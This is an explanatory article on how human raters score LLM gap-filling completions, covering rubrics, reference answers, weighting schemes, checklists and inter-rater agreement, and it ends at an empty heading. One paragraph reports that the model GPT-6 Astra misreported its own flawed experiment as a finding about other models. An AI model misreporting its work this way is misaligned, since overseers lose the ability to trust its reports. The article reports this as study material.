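# Rubric-based human grading of LLM text completions: how criteria, reference answers and rater expertise shape the scores

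## The task: filling a gap in a passage

Rubric-based human grading of text completions is a way to measure how well large language models (LLMs) write. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Researchers cut a piece out of a passage that a person wrote and ask several models to fill the gap. People then score each attempt using a rubric, which is a set of written rules. The researchers rank the models by their average scores.

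The *context* is the text before and after the gap, and a *completion* is the text a model writes to fill it. A *rater* is the person who scores the completion. The model and the rater both see the context, but only the rater sees the *rubric* and the *reference completion*. The rubric is a set of written rules for what to judge and what earns each score, here from 1 to 5. Each quality it covers, such as consistency with the context, is a *criterion*. The reference completion is a sample answer with a fixed place on that scale, usually the passage that the researchers cut out.

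A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, describes two collections of writing tasks that include gaps to fill. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,302 tasks in Chinese. Of these, 379 are gaps, and the rest require a whole text, written from either detailed guidance or little more than a topic and a summary. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes C3EBench, which has 1,258 tasks in Chinese and English, 350 of them gaps. Both papers print the same guideline for raters.

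### From one missing word to missing paragraphs

Gap-filling is much older than language models. In 1953 Wilson Taylor, an American journalism researcher, introduced the cloze test to measure how readable a passage is. He deleted single words, asked readers to fill them in, and counted how many they restored exactly. Each gap had one right answer, so a clerk with an answer key could score the test. Taylor also tried giving credit for synonyms and found it made little difference to how the passages compared.

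Later versions of the task had bigger gaps but still had an answer key. In the Story Cloze Test of 2016, for instance, a computer program read a four-sentence story and chose the sensible ending from two options. When a program must instead write a missing part that is several paragraphs long, there is no answer key.

One item, printed in both Tsinghua papers, shows why the task is difficult. The passage is a commentary in four numbered parts on why innovation matters to China, and the gap is at the start of part two. Straight after the gap, the author says there are many more stories like this, then turns to the core technologies that other countries can withhold. The missing text therefore has to tell a story that leads towards that complaint. In the original, foreign sellers around 1960 wanted either three kilograms of gold or six tons of shrimp for a set of machine bearings that weighed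 three kilograms. No reader could work out the shrimp from the context, and a model doesn't need to. Another true story about an import that China once struggled to get would fit equally well while sharing hardly a phrase with the original.

This is the usual argument against scoring by exact match, or by looser programs such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words a completion shares with the reference. The argument is right about single completions, but the evidence on whole models supports it less well. Feng and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human ones by system-level correlation, which takes each model's average score from each source and measures how closely the two sets of averages move together (1 is a perfect match). On the gap-filling items, a simple form of BLEU reached 0.85 and a form of ROUGE reached 0.87. The team's own far more elaborate method, which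 has language models score separate qualities of the writing and then weights the results, also reached 0.87.

Word counting ranked the models about as well as any other method did. With only nine completions per item, there are few models to rank, and small differences between such correlations are not meaningful. Length may also explain part of the match. Longer completions tended to get higher scores from the team's automatic method (a correlation of 0.38), and overlap with the reference drops when a completion is much too short.

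A metric that ranks honestly written texts reliably can still be easy to game. In another test, Feng and colleagues took 50 model-written texts and copied up to three paragraphs of each to other places in the same text. The average BLEU score rose from 24.7 to 28.9, although a human rater would notice the repetition at once.

### How an item is made

Every item starts from a finished human text. For HoWToBench, the team collected writing from Chinese websites for literature, commentary, model essays and official documents. One language model sorted the texts by genre, another graded their quality from 1 to 5, and the team discarded anything below 4. The gap-filling items come only from the creative part of the collection, which includes argumentative pieces as well as fiction, poetry, prose and essays, but not documents such as contracts.

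People then made the gaps by hand, removing one to ten whole paragraphs. Feng and colleagues describe the removed parts as key portions of the text but give no further rule for choosing them. The removed text becomes the reference, except where the team's experts preferred a model's version and substituted it. On average, the context is about 2,016 Chinese characters long and the reference is 431.

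A model helped human annotators choose the gaps when they built the C3EBench items. It is prompted to find a "golden segment", a continuous stretch of 20–50% of the text that shows the piece's writing at its best, and to copy it word for word. The segment should have sophisticated vocabulary, striking imagery or an unexpected turn, and it should matter to the argument or the plot.

The choice of gap affects how hard the task is. A randomly chosen gap would often fall on a dull linking passage, which a competent model could match easily. If the gap instead covers the author's best paragraphs, every model has to match them with less of the author's best writing left in the context to learn from.

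The golden-segment rule probably did not govern all of C3EBench, however. If every reference made up at least 20% of its text, the average reference would have to be at least a quarter as long as the average context. The English references easily meet this condition, averaging 409 against 952 for their contexts. The Chinese references average 422 against 2,037, or about a fifth, so some of them must be shorter than the prompt allows. The Chinese averages are also very close to those in HoWToBench. The prompt is written for essays, stories, novel chapters and speeches, which suits the English websites the team used. It is likely that most of the Chinese gaps are the older, hand-cut ones and that the model chose the English ones.

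Both collections draw heavily on public websites, so a model's training data may include the missing paragraphs. In that case, filling the gap is partly a test of memory. Neither paper reports a check for this.

The model receives very little besides the context. The template opens with "Please fill in the blanks in the following", names the genre, and points to the marker that replaces the missing text. It ends with an instruction to consider the context comprehensively and ensure quality. The English instructions in C3EBench are all 19 words long, and the printed example calls the passage only an "article". By contrast, the templates for writing a whole text supply a topic, a summary and an approximate word count. A model filling a gap has to infer from the surrounding text what should happen there, in whose voice, and how long the missing part was.

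The two papers differ on how hard the task is. Feng and colleagues designed gap-filling as the easiest of HoWToBench's three levels, since the context supplies so much information. Averaged over ten models, the automatic scores were about 5.6 out of 10 for gap-filling, 5.5 for writing from detailed guidance and 5.3 for writing from a bare brief. In C3EBench, no model averaged above 4.6 out of 10 on gap-filling, while the best models reached 7.7 or more on each of the other tasks. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop to the lack of explicit instructions. But HoWToBench used the same bare template and shows no such drop, so the template can't be the whole explanation. The judges, the judging prompts and some of the passages also differ between the papers, and any of these could account for the discrepancy.

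### The completions that people scored

Those averages came from software, while people scored a much smaller sample. The team drew 221 of the 1,302 HoWToBench tasks at random, spread evenly over the genres, and 67 of these were gap-filling items. Each item had nine completions from different models, and two raters scored every completion, for a total of 603 completions and 1,206 individual scores. According to the guideline, the rater's screen held three responses, A, B and C, so raters may have worked through the nine in batches, though neither paper explains this.

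The *RAVEL* sample is different: 200 tasks, 50 of them gaps, again with nine outputs each, and from a newer set of models.

| | HoWToBench | C3EBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling items | 379 Chinese | 200 Chinese, 150 English |
| Who chose the gaps | People | People, with a model's help |
| Items with human scores | 67 of 221 | 50 of 200 |
| Completions per item | 9 | 9 |
| Models in the main results | 10, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 14, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |

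These two studies don't back each other up. The papers share their lead authors and their guideline, and they describe the same 36 raters in almost the same words. Their figures for inter-rater agreement (how closely different raters score the same completions) are also identical to the second decimal. Two samples of different sizes, with writing from different models, are unlikely to produce identical figures by chance.

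Other numbers also appear in both papers. Each reports a 1.4% error rate for sorting texts by genre, but HoWToBench credits the sorting to GPT-4o and *RAVEL* to GPT-5.2. The quality grades for the source texts are also identical, though one paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader and the other names Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The team most likely carried data and descriptions over from one project to the other and updated some details. Either way, the agreement figures count as only one piece of evidence, and it isn't clear which sample they belong to.

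### Why people still do the grading

Paying people to read several versions of the same missing paragraphs is slow. The obvious substitute is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores text in place of a person, and both papers use LLM judges for their main results. When Feng and colleagues tested their judge on pairs of gap-filling completions that people had already scored, it preferred the same completion as the raters 88% of the time. But checking a judge this way requires human scores.

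Checking model judges against one another can't replace checking them against people. Feng and colleagues tried five models as judges on their whole-text tasks. The judges agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations above 0.5, but two of them, from the GLM and GPT families, agreed very poorly with people. Feng and colleagues suspect shared biases, which could lead a panel of such judges to agree on the wrong scores.

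Those judges are now old, and newer models are far more capable, but evidence from October 2026 suggests that their judgement still falls short of a good employee's. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts, and holds them to the same standard as employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a token budget (a cap on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models under test, not as the result of its own mistake.

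In November Epoch published a hand-graded test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch's tasks are research and design work, so the result applies to literary prose only by analogy.

Feng and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that automatic methods that score text without a reference are often biased towards text similar to the judge's own. Gap-filling supplies a reference, usually written by a person, but a judge that still had this bias would score completions too high relative to that reference, especially those that resemble its own writing. This is a good reason to keep people involved in grading until someone shows that automatic judges of fiction and essays don't have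 the bias.

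## The scoring rule, step by step

Feng and colleagues' guideline for raters has two stages. The rater first looks for faults, and a single fault is enough to fail a completion, however good the rest is. If there are no faults, the rater compares the completion with the reference completion, which counts as a 4 on a five-point scale with a pass mark of 3.

| Score | What earns it | Must the rater name an error? |
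|---|---|---|
| 5 | Meets all the absolute criteria and is better than the reference | No |
| 4 | Meets them all and is about as good as the reference | No |
| 3 | Meets them all but is weaker than the reference | No |
| 2 | Fails one or two absolute criteria | Yes |
| 1 | Fails more than two absolute criteria, has a serious safety problem, or does not follow the instruction | Yes |

A completion must meet three *absolute criteria* to score 3 or more, regardless of the reference. They are consistency with the context, accuracy and fluency. The guideline gives no reasons for choosing these three.

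*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the two newer papers, had already used a similar rule. It tested Chinese-language models on a ten-point scale, with GPT-4 as the main grader. An answer with a serious error or harmful content got a 1 or 2, the reference answer counted as an 8, and only clearly better answers could get a 9 or 10. In the gap-filling studies, human raters applied the rule.

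### From the first reading to the score

The rater first reads the text on both sides of the gap closely enough to follow its argument or story. Feng and colleagues recommend splitting the screen and pasting the passage into a web page that displays its formatting, then comparing each completion with the reference.

Next, the rater decides which words to grade. Models often add conversational text to their answers, such as an opening offer to help, and the rater ignores it. If a model gives several versions of the missing text, the rater grades only the first, even if a later one is better. Otherwise a model could raise its score by making more attempts.

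The rater then checks the facts, looking up quotations, published knowledge, statistics, historical and news events, details about real places and companies, and specialist matters such as the names of diseases. A statement that contradicts common sense, such as that the sun rises in the west, is also an error.

The rater can now test the absolute criteria, the broadest of which is consistency. To be consistent, the completion has to keep the passage's format, narrator, logic and tone, but it doesn't have to resemble the reference. It also can't contradict facts the passage has established or repeat what the passage has already told.

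Accuracy concerns facts from outside the passage. A completion that puts a real battle in the wrong year is inaccurate, whereas one that turns a character's brown eyes blue is inconsistent. The shorter version of the guideline that Feng and colleagues print in *RAVEL* lists both kinds of fact under one heading.

Fluency covers grammar, contradictions within the completion, stray symbols, numbering in the wrong order, needless repetition (including an unnecessary "firstly, secondly"), and mixed languages. A Chinese completion may keep a familiar name such as KFC in English, but "WC" should become the Chinese word for toilet.

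If the completion meets all three criteria, the rater compares it with the reference on language, richness of content, technique and emotion. Good language means accurate, varied words in flexible sentences. Rich content means apt quotations, poetry or allusions. Good technique means skilful use of rhetorical devices, and emotion should be natural and forceful. The rater then gives a 3, 4 or 5.

The scoring rule rewards quotations, but each one is another fact to check, and one misremembered line of poetry can lower a likely 5 to a 2.

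If the completion fails a criterion, the rater gives it a 1 or 2 and picks an error type from a drop-down menu, so every failing score in the data should come with a reason. Each error type on the menu is a *penalty item*, a fault that forces the score below 3 and that the rater must name.

In the last step, a completion's score drops to 1 if it doesn't follow the instruction or has a serious safety problem, even if it had earned a 5. The safety list covers violent, bloody, horrifying, obscene and abusive content, and anything that encourages self-harm, murder, revenge on society or other crimes. It also covers defaming national leaders or governments, and misrepresenting a national leader's speeches.

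The last two rules are political and unrelated to writing quality. They could affect real items such as the Chinese commentary on innovation, which quotes Xi Jinping, China's leader, several times. A model that misquoted a scientist there would normally get a 2 for inaccuracy, while one that misquoted Xi would get a 1. The guideline doesn't explain where criticism of a government becomes defamation, so each rater has to decide.

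The rule also fits fiction poorly. A missing scene in a ghost story may need to be horrifying, but the safety list has no exception for genre. Such scenes should be rare, though, because Feng and colleagues removed unsafe content from the passages and references.

### Three completions, scored

In *RAVEL*, Feng and colleagues print a simplified version of one English item, an essay about *Alone Together*, American sociologist Sherry Turkle's book on how technology affects human relationships. Just before the gap, the essay introduces the book's subject, which is how information and communication technology (ICT) affects people's desire for company and wastes their time. Just after the gap, the essay compares technology to a revolution and reports Turkle's opinion that further advances are inevitable.

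The reference fills the gap with general statements: people are social, Turkle argues that ICT can meet their social needs, people who are too busy to go out may use sites like Facebook, and dating sites help people find soul mates.

The three completions below are inventions, written to show how the rule works. Completion A is sound but plain:

> People need company. Turkle writes about people who look for it through technology. They use phones and computers to talk to each other. This can take a lot of time. Technology is useful, but it also has some problems.

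Completion B is better than the reference:

> Turkle argues that technology tempts people to skip the effort that companionship takes. People can edit a message before sending it, which they can't do with a spoken remark. A lonely student opens Facebook planning to stay five minutes, stays an hour and feels no less alone. Turkle finds that people can hardly bear a moment by themselves, and engineers keep building devices to fill such moments.

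Completion C reads well but contains a false fact:

> Loneliness is an old problem, and Turkle, a professor at Stanford University, doubts that technology can cure it quickly. She argues that people who message their friends all day have some company but seldom have a real conversation, and that each hour on a screen is an hour away from the people beside them.

Completion A stays on topic, keeps the essay's impersonal voice, and has no false claims or language errors, so it scores at least a 3. It mentions lost time, which the reference leaves out, and a generous rater might count that in its favour. But it has no examples, its vocabulary is flat, and its last sentence could end almost any essay on technology. It is weaker than the reference, so it gets a 3.

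The rater has to check what completion B attributes to Turkle. Her Scientific American interview, *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, supports B's last sentence. She describes "a tremendous lack of tolerance for being alone" and gives the example of people who reach for a device at stop signs and in checkout lines. The rest of B is consistent and fluent. It has a sharper contrast and a more vivid example than the reference, and its closing mention of new devices leads into the sentences after the gap, so it gets a 5.

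Completion C would probably score 4 or 5 on style alone, but it fails on accuracy because a textbook's note on Turkle, who wrote the essay *The Flight from Conversation*, lists her as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). C meets the other two criteria, so it gets a 2, and the rater picks a factual error from the menu. C scores lower than A, even though it is better written, because the rater never reaches the comparison with the reference.

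A strict rater could fail the reference answer for accuracy. It reports Turkle as arguing that ICT can meet social needs, which is misleading at best. Her book is subtitled *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*, and she tells Scientific American that always-on technology threatens some basic human strengths. But raters don't test the reference, which always counts as a 4, so a model could get a 2 for making the same claim.

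### Where the wording is unclear

The printed guideline appears to be a translation from Chinese, which may explain some of its problems. Its example of mixed languages, "I say this is not okay", is entirely in English. Feng and colleagues' *HoWToBench* also includes a prompt for an LLM judge that contains what looks like the original example, a Chinese sentence with the English word "say" in the middle. The raters may have had clearer instructions than the printed ones.

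The most serious problem is how to choose between scores of 1 and 2. Under the score definitions, the rater counts unmet criteria. Under the list of penalty items, the rater deducts one or two points for an inconsistency or a factual error, depending on how bad it is, two for mixing languages, and one for a stray symbol. The guideline never gives the starting score for these deductions.

| Starting score | After losing 1 point | After losing 2 points |
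|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The guideline doesn't state a starting score, but it is almost certainly 3. Any penalty item is supposed to bring the score below 3, and only a starting score of 3 always does that. The guideline's one worked figure, for mixed languages, also fits: "deduct 2 points (score 1 point)". The team's prompt for an LLM judge of logic does give a starting score, 8 out of 10.

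Even with a starting score of 3, the two methods can disagree. A completion whose only fault is mixing languages fails one criterion, fluency. Counting criteria gives it a 2, while deducting points gives it a 1. A completion with a slightly wrong date and a stray symbol gets the same two scores, because it fails two criteria and loses two points.

In the definition of a 1, "more than 2" unmet criteria means all three, since there are only three criteria. A fluent, accurate paragraph on the wrong subject fails only consistency, so it gets a 2, the same as completion C with its one wrong university, unless the rater decides that it hasn't followed the instruction. Some raters might instead count the parts of consistency separately, such as format, narrator and tone, and then failing three of those would be enough for a 1.

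The reference's place on the scale is less of a worry. Two lines of the guideline put it at 4, and a third describes it as "scored out of 5", which probably just means that the scale goes up to 5. But a rater who thought the reference deserved a 5 would also give a 5 to completions that only matched it, and would have no higher score for better ones.

Length is harder to score because the rules give no threshold for when a short completion becomes a format error. *HoWToBench* notes that a completion may differ in length from the reference without penalty, but it counts a single sentence as a format error if the paragraphs around the gap are long. These rules are compatible, because the first compares the completion with the reference and the second compares it with the context. But the gap can stand for as many as ten paragraphs, and if a model fills it with one, the rater has to decide whether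 the completion is just short or in the wrong format. *RAVEL* keeps the format error but drops the note on length, so a rater who had only that version might be stricter with short completions.

### How two careful raters can disagree

Suppose two raters follow these instructions carefully and both score completion B. The first finds it livelier than the reference and gives it a 5. The second thinks the lonely student on Facebook doesn't fit the stiff, general sentences around the gap. Consistency of style is part of an absolute criterion, so the second rater gives B a 2, which is harsh but allowed by the instructions. The same conflict can arise wherever the context is weakly written, because a completion with better language than the reference may no longer match the surrounding text.

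The two raters could also disagree about Completion C. One counts a single unmet criterion and gives it a 2. The other thinks an essay about Turkle's work should at least get her university right, so this rater treats the error as severe, deducts two points from 3 and gives it a 1.

Scores from 3 to 5 depend even more on the rater, because the guideline lists four aspects of quality without explaining how to weigh them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One answer passes only the first two of four criteria, and the other passes only the last two. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the last two do. The rubric allows either weighting, so it doesn't determine a winner.

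A completion with richer language but less emotion than the reference could get a 5 from a rater who cares most about language, a 3 from one who cares most about emotion, and a 4 from one who thinks the differences cancel out.

Graders may not notice they are making this choice. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact result on each criterion and told them to declare no winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Some picks changed when the two answers swapped places. All 577 picks that stayed the same went to the answer ahead on more criteria, a method the instructions had forbidden. These models answered without reasoning first, and models that did reason broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But better reasoning can't supply weights that the rubric leaves out, and a human rater using the gap-filling guideline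 can't decline to choose, because every completion needs a score.

Agreeing on weights would remove only some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues also examined MultiPref, a collection of people's comparisons of model answers, using a rule that needs no weights. An answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule contradicted a rater's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the researchers applied it to that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when they applied it to the average of other raters' scores. Raters' verdicts rarely contradicted their own scores, but different raters scored the same answers differently on the criteria.

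Such differences aren't always mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an ambiguous item or criterion can have more than one correct rating. The gap-filling studies still keep a single number. Feng and colleagues average the two raters' scores, so completion B, with a 5 and a 2, would get 3.5. That is halfway between "weaker than the reference" and "about as good", and neither rater chose either of those ratings.

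Better wording can make a large difference. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating language software chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% with rubrics from a Gemini model, and guessing would give about 50%. The gap-filling guideline is much more detailed than a bad rubric, so repairing it would probably help less, but the repairs would take little work. Dropping the deductions would remove the main conflict between 1 and 2. Adding a few scored samples, which the guideline lacks, could show raters how much a clash of style or a small factual slip should lower the score.

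## Choosing the criteria and turning them into a score

Feng and colleagues ask raters for a single score and let them weigh the criteria themselves, so raters can disagree about how much language matters relative to emotion. This is *holistic scoring*, in which the rater considers all the qualities of a text together. In *analytic scoring*, the rater scores each criterion separately, and the researchers combine the scores with a formula they chose in advance.

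The gap-filling guideline is a mixture: its three absolute criteria are yes/no checks, while the choice between 3, 4 and 5 is holistic.

The choice of scheme matters most for a good text with one bad fault, like Completion C, the well-written paragraph that puts Sherry Turkle at the wrong university. An analytic rater might give C 9 out of 10 each for consistency, fluency and style, but 4 for accuracy, which averages 7.75. Completion A, which is plain but correct, might get 8 each for consistency and fluency, 4 for style and 9 for accuracy, which averages 7.25. Averaging lets good style make up for a factual error, so C ranks above A, the reverse of their order under the guideline.

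The guideline's approach makes sense for text that someone will publish without checking, but it discards a lot of information about writing ability. Two models that each get one date wrong both score 2, even if one writes far better.

### Which qualities to name

Howcroft and colleagues (2020) reviewed twenty years of studies in which people judged computer-written text. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rubric for explanations, reports that fluency, appropriateness and clarity were among the most common criteria in those studies.

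Studies can use the same name for a criterion, such as "coherence", and mean different things by it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026; AES stands for automated essay scoring) analyses the marks that trained raters gave to German students. For those raters, a coherent answer was consistent and free of contradictions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues separate coherence, which concerns the ideas, from cohesion, which concerns the language. Feng and colleagues' automatic scoring method treats coherence and logic as different criteria, while their guideline for human raters puts contradictions within a completion under fluency. If a character dies in one paragraph and is alive in the next, the completion could therefore lose marks for coherence, logic or fluency, depending on the rubric. Comparing "fluency scores" across studies is risky for the same reason.

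Galvan-Sosa and colleagues cut a long list of qualities from earlier research to eight. They dropped qualities that fit only some tasks. They also dropped clarity because it was too vague, but kept a narrower version, "stance clarity", meaning that the writer's position is unambiguous. The gap-filling guideline could use similar cuts. Its raters have to judge whether emotion is natural and forceful, and two raters who disagreed about that would have no obvious way to settle it.

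A badly chosen set of criteria can do more damage than a weak grader. When the *RubricBench* team tested human-written rubrics against a Gemini model's, it used Gemini as a grader alongside the two people:

| Grader | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Switching to the worse rubrics lowered the human graders' performance by 31 percentage points and Gemini's by 29. Replacing the human graders with Gemini lowered performance by only 9 points with the good rubrics and 7 with the bad ones.

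In one item, a user asks for a Java program that converts database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric requires the answer to admit this. The model-written rubric instead requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. A grader who carefully follows the model-written rubric will reject the honest answer and accept the one that falsely claims to handle every case.

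The drop is probably larger here than on ordinary material, because *RubricBench* uses pairs selected for difficulty. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, and a grader without the right criteria will often prefer it. But gap-filling is difficult in a similar way, because much of what a completion must do is unstated, and the word "consistency" in the rubric gives a rater little help in working it out.

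### Weights can reverse a ranking

Once the criteria are settled, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Feng and colleagues' automatic method does this with an explicit formula, which arranges the criteria as a tree. Language models score the lowest branches, and each higher score is a weighted sum of the scores below it:

Overall score = (w_C × content) + (w_F × format) + (w_I × impression)

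Content = (w₁ × coherence) + (w₂ × logic) + (w₃ × richness) + (w₄ × opening and ending)

Each w is a weight, and the weights within a branch add up to 1. Format is split into smaller branches, while impression is a single holistic score. For content, a language model sets new weights for every writing instruction. The weights of the three main branches depend on how many smaller branches each one has, so the same formula works for gap-filling, where format may be left out.

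Suppose two completions, D and E, get the content scores below. D is well reasoned but thin, and E is vivid but loosely argued. The scores and weights are invented, except for the weight of about 10% on openings and endings, which Feng and colleagues found in every genre.

| Criterion | D | E | Weight for an argument | Weight for a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic | 8 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
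| Richness | 5 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Opening and ending | 6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Content score with argument weights** | **7.2** | **6.6** | | |
| **Content score with story weights** | **6.0** | **7.8** | | |

D scores 0.6 higher than the other completion with the argument weights and 1.8 lower with the story weights. If openings and endings stay at 10%, the ranking reverses when richness exceeds 30% of the total weight. A plain average gives both completions 6.75.

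For some gaps, neither set of weights is obviously right. The commentary on innovation is an argument, but its missing passage is a story about shrimp, gold and machine bearings. In Feng and colleagues' formula, the model sets the weights based on the instruction, and a gap-filling instruction contains little besides the genre. The story would therefore get weights meant for an argument.

The formula also allows weights between −1 and 1. With a negative weight, a completion would lose points for doing better on that criterion. This seems hard to justify for any criterion, and restricting weights to positive numbers would be a simple fix.

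This planning made little difference to the ranking of models on gap-filling. The system-level correlation with human scores was 0.87 with planned weights and 0.85 with a plain average. Nine models form 36 pairs, and the rank correlations that Feng and colleagues report (0.67 and 0.56) imply that about 30 pairs were in the same order as the human raters put them with planned weights, and about 28 with a plain average. Over all their tasks, planned weights raised the correlation more, from 0.89 to 0.93.

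Letting the judge choose its criteria, scores and weights in one response worked much worse, with a correlation between 0.63 and 0.73 on gap-filling. Feng and colleagues blame unstable weighting. Their measure of how much each criterion's share of the total varied over five repeated runs was 0.273 for this judge and 0.080 for their own method. The comparison favors their method because they tracked only its weights, while for the other judge they tracked each score divided by the total, which changes whenever a score changes. Still, fixing the criteria beforehand seems to have helped far more than fine-tuning the weights.

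The impression score did surprisingly well alone. Feng and colleagues tested it on their whole-text tasks, but not on gap-filling. When the model wrote from detailed guidance, the impression score had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, compared with 0.85 for the full tree. When the model wrote from a bare brief, the correlations were 0.90 for the impression score and 0.89 for the full tree. The impression score may have done well partly because the human scores were also single overall numbers, which gives a holistic judge an advantage.

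### Checklists

A checklist replaces a few broad criteria with many narrow questions, usually answered yes or no. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) applies checklists to long professional documents such as summaries of court cases and notes on medical visits. Experts designed or validated the lists, which average 5 to 41 items depending on the task. Writing the list for court cases took more than ten hours of expert time.

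Software does the grading. For each item, a language model pulls out the relevant information from the document under test and from an expert's reference document. Another model then compares the two. Recall is the share of items for which the tested document contains what the reference has. Precision is the share for which the reference contains what the tested document has. The final score, F1, combines them:

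F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a summary gets 0.6 for precision and 0.4 for recall, its F1 is 0.48. Models from early 2025 supplied some content for more than 67% of the items, but the best of them averaged an F1 of only 26.8%. A checklist that gave credit for mentioning any legal remedy, even the wrong one, would have greatly overstated those models' performance.

Copying this method for gap-filling would be a mistake. A checklist built from the original passage in the Chinese commentary would ask about shrimp, and any other story would fail. The *RubricBench* writers avoided this sort of problem by drafting each item from the instruction alone, before seeing any answers. Someone could do the same with the text around a gap. For the commentary, the questions might be:

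- Does the completion tell a specific story about something China needed from abroad?
- Does the story show why depending on foreign suppliers was costly?
- Can the next sentence, about there being many more such stories, follow directly?

A rater could answer these three questions quickly. But a dull completion could pass all three, so raters would still need some way to recognise good writing.

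*Art or Artifice?* (2023) was an early attempt to do that with yes/no questions. Its 14 tests for short stories are adapted from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which scores people on fluency (here, having many ideas), flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten people with expertise in creative writing applied the tests to 48 stories. They agreed moderately on single tests and strongly on all the tests taken together. Stories by the models of 2023 were three to ten times less likely to pass a test than stories by expert writers. That comparison is now out of date, but there is no reason to think that human agreement on such tests has changed.

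Galvan-Sosa and colleagues ask their yes/no questions in a fixed order and stop when an explanation fails, instead of adding up the answers. A basic explanation must contain a decision and a reason, and it is good only if it also meets six standards, such as correct grammar and conciseness. Only good explanations go on to the questions about evidence. As with the gap-filling guideline, a single fault can decide the rating. Few explanations were bad, but among the bad basic ones that language models wrote, at least 97% failed on conciseness. With a slightly looser standard for conciseness, almost none of the models' basic explanations would have been rated bad.

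Giving every item in a rubric equal weight is still a choice about weighting, and splitting one quality into three items triples its weight. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams by dividing the number of items an answer meets by the total. One question, about what the molecule ATP does in muscle contraction, has three items: ATP supplies energy, it lets two proteins separate, and those proteins are actin and myosin. An answer that misses only the separation gets 6.67 out of 10, the same as one that misses only the proteins' names, although most biology teachers would probably prefer the second answer.

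### Are yes/no checks more reliable?

Yes/no checklists can look very reliable. Santos and colleagues had two people apply their checklists to answers from five models, and each person made 200 yes/no judgements. The two agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

However, the questions were unusually easy to agree on. A language model had drawn the items from official answers, so graders mostly looked for a stated fact. The human graders covered only 11 exam questions. Santos and colleagues had also removed the essay question from the exams before building their collection, so we can infer little about agreement on essays from the figure of 0.82.

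A better test is to have the same raters score the same texts on different kinds of criteria. Baumartz and colleagues did this with 631 answers from economics and medicine students. Most answers had two to five raters, who had been trained, completed a trial round and discussed the results beforehand. The table shows their agreement on the four economics tasks, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The averages are simple means of the published figures.

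| Criterion | Scale | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent economic argument | Yes/no | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Clear conclusion | Yes/no | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Refers to the problem | Yes/no | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Arguments for and against | Yes/no | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Coherence | 0 to 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Number of arguments | 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Total score | Average of the above | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

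Raters agreed slightly less on the yes/no criteria than on the graded ones. Part of the difference comes from the statistic, because this version of alpha treats a 2 and a 3 as a near miss but a yes and a no as a complete disagreement. Still, the results show no sign that yes/no questions make raters agree. Whether an answer contains a coherent economic argument is a matter of degree, so each rater has to decide how much coherence is enough for a yes.

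The medical tasks show this more clearly. In one, students explained circulation problems after a spider bite, and three raters answered yes/no questions about each response. On six questions about whether the student mentioned a particular treatment or measure, alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.93. On four about the affected organs and their symptoms, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.46. The raters, the responses and the yes/no format were the same, so the difference must come from the content of the questions. Raters agree much more about whether a response mentions a treatment than about whether an explanation is good enough to count.

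Yes/no checks seem reliable mostly because researchers use them for things that are easy to check. Ruan and colleagues say they chose tasks for which a well-defined rubric was possible. For gap-filling, a checklist should work well for catching wrong dates, repeated paragraphs and a switch of narrator, but it would probably do little for assessing richness or emotion. *RubricBench* acknowledges that a list of yes/no items may miss the continuous nature of quality in creative writing.

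Low alphas also need careful interpretation. On one economics task, raters agreed unanimously in 93% of cases on whether the student had made a serious attempt, but alpha was only 0.15. Almost every rating was a yes, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and the few disputed cases lowered alpha. The safety check in the gap-filling guideline would have the same problem, because nearly all completions are harmless.

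### Why totals agree better than their parts

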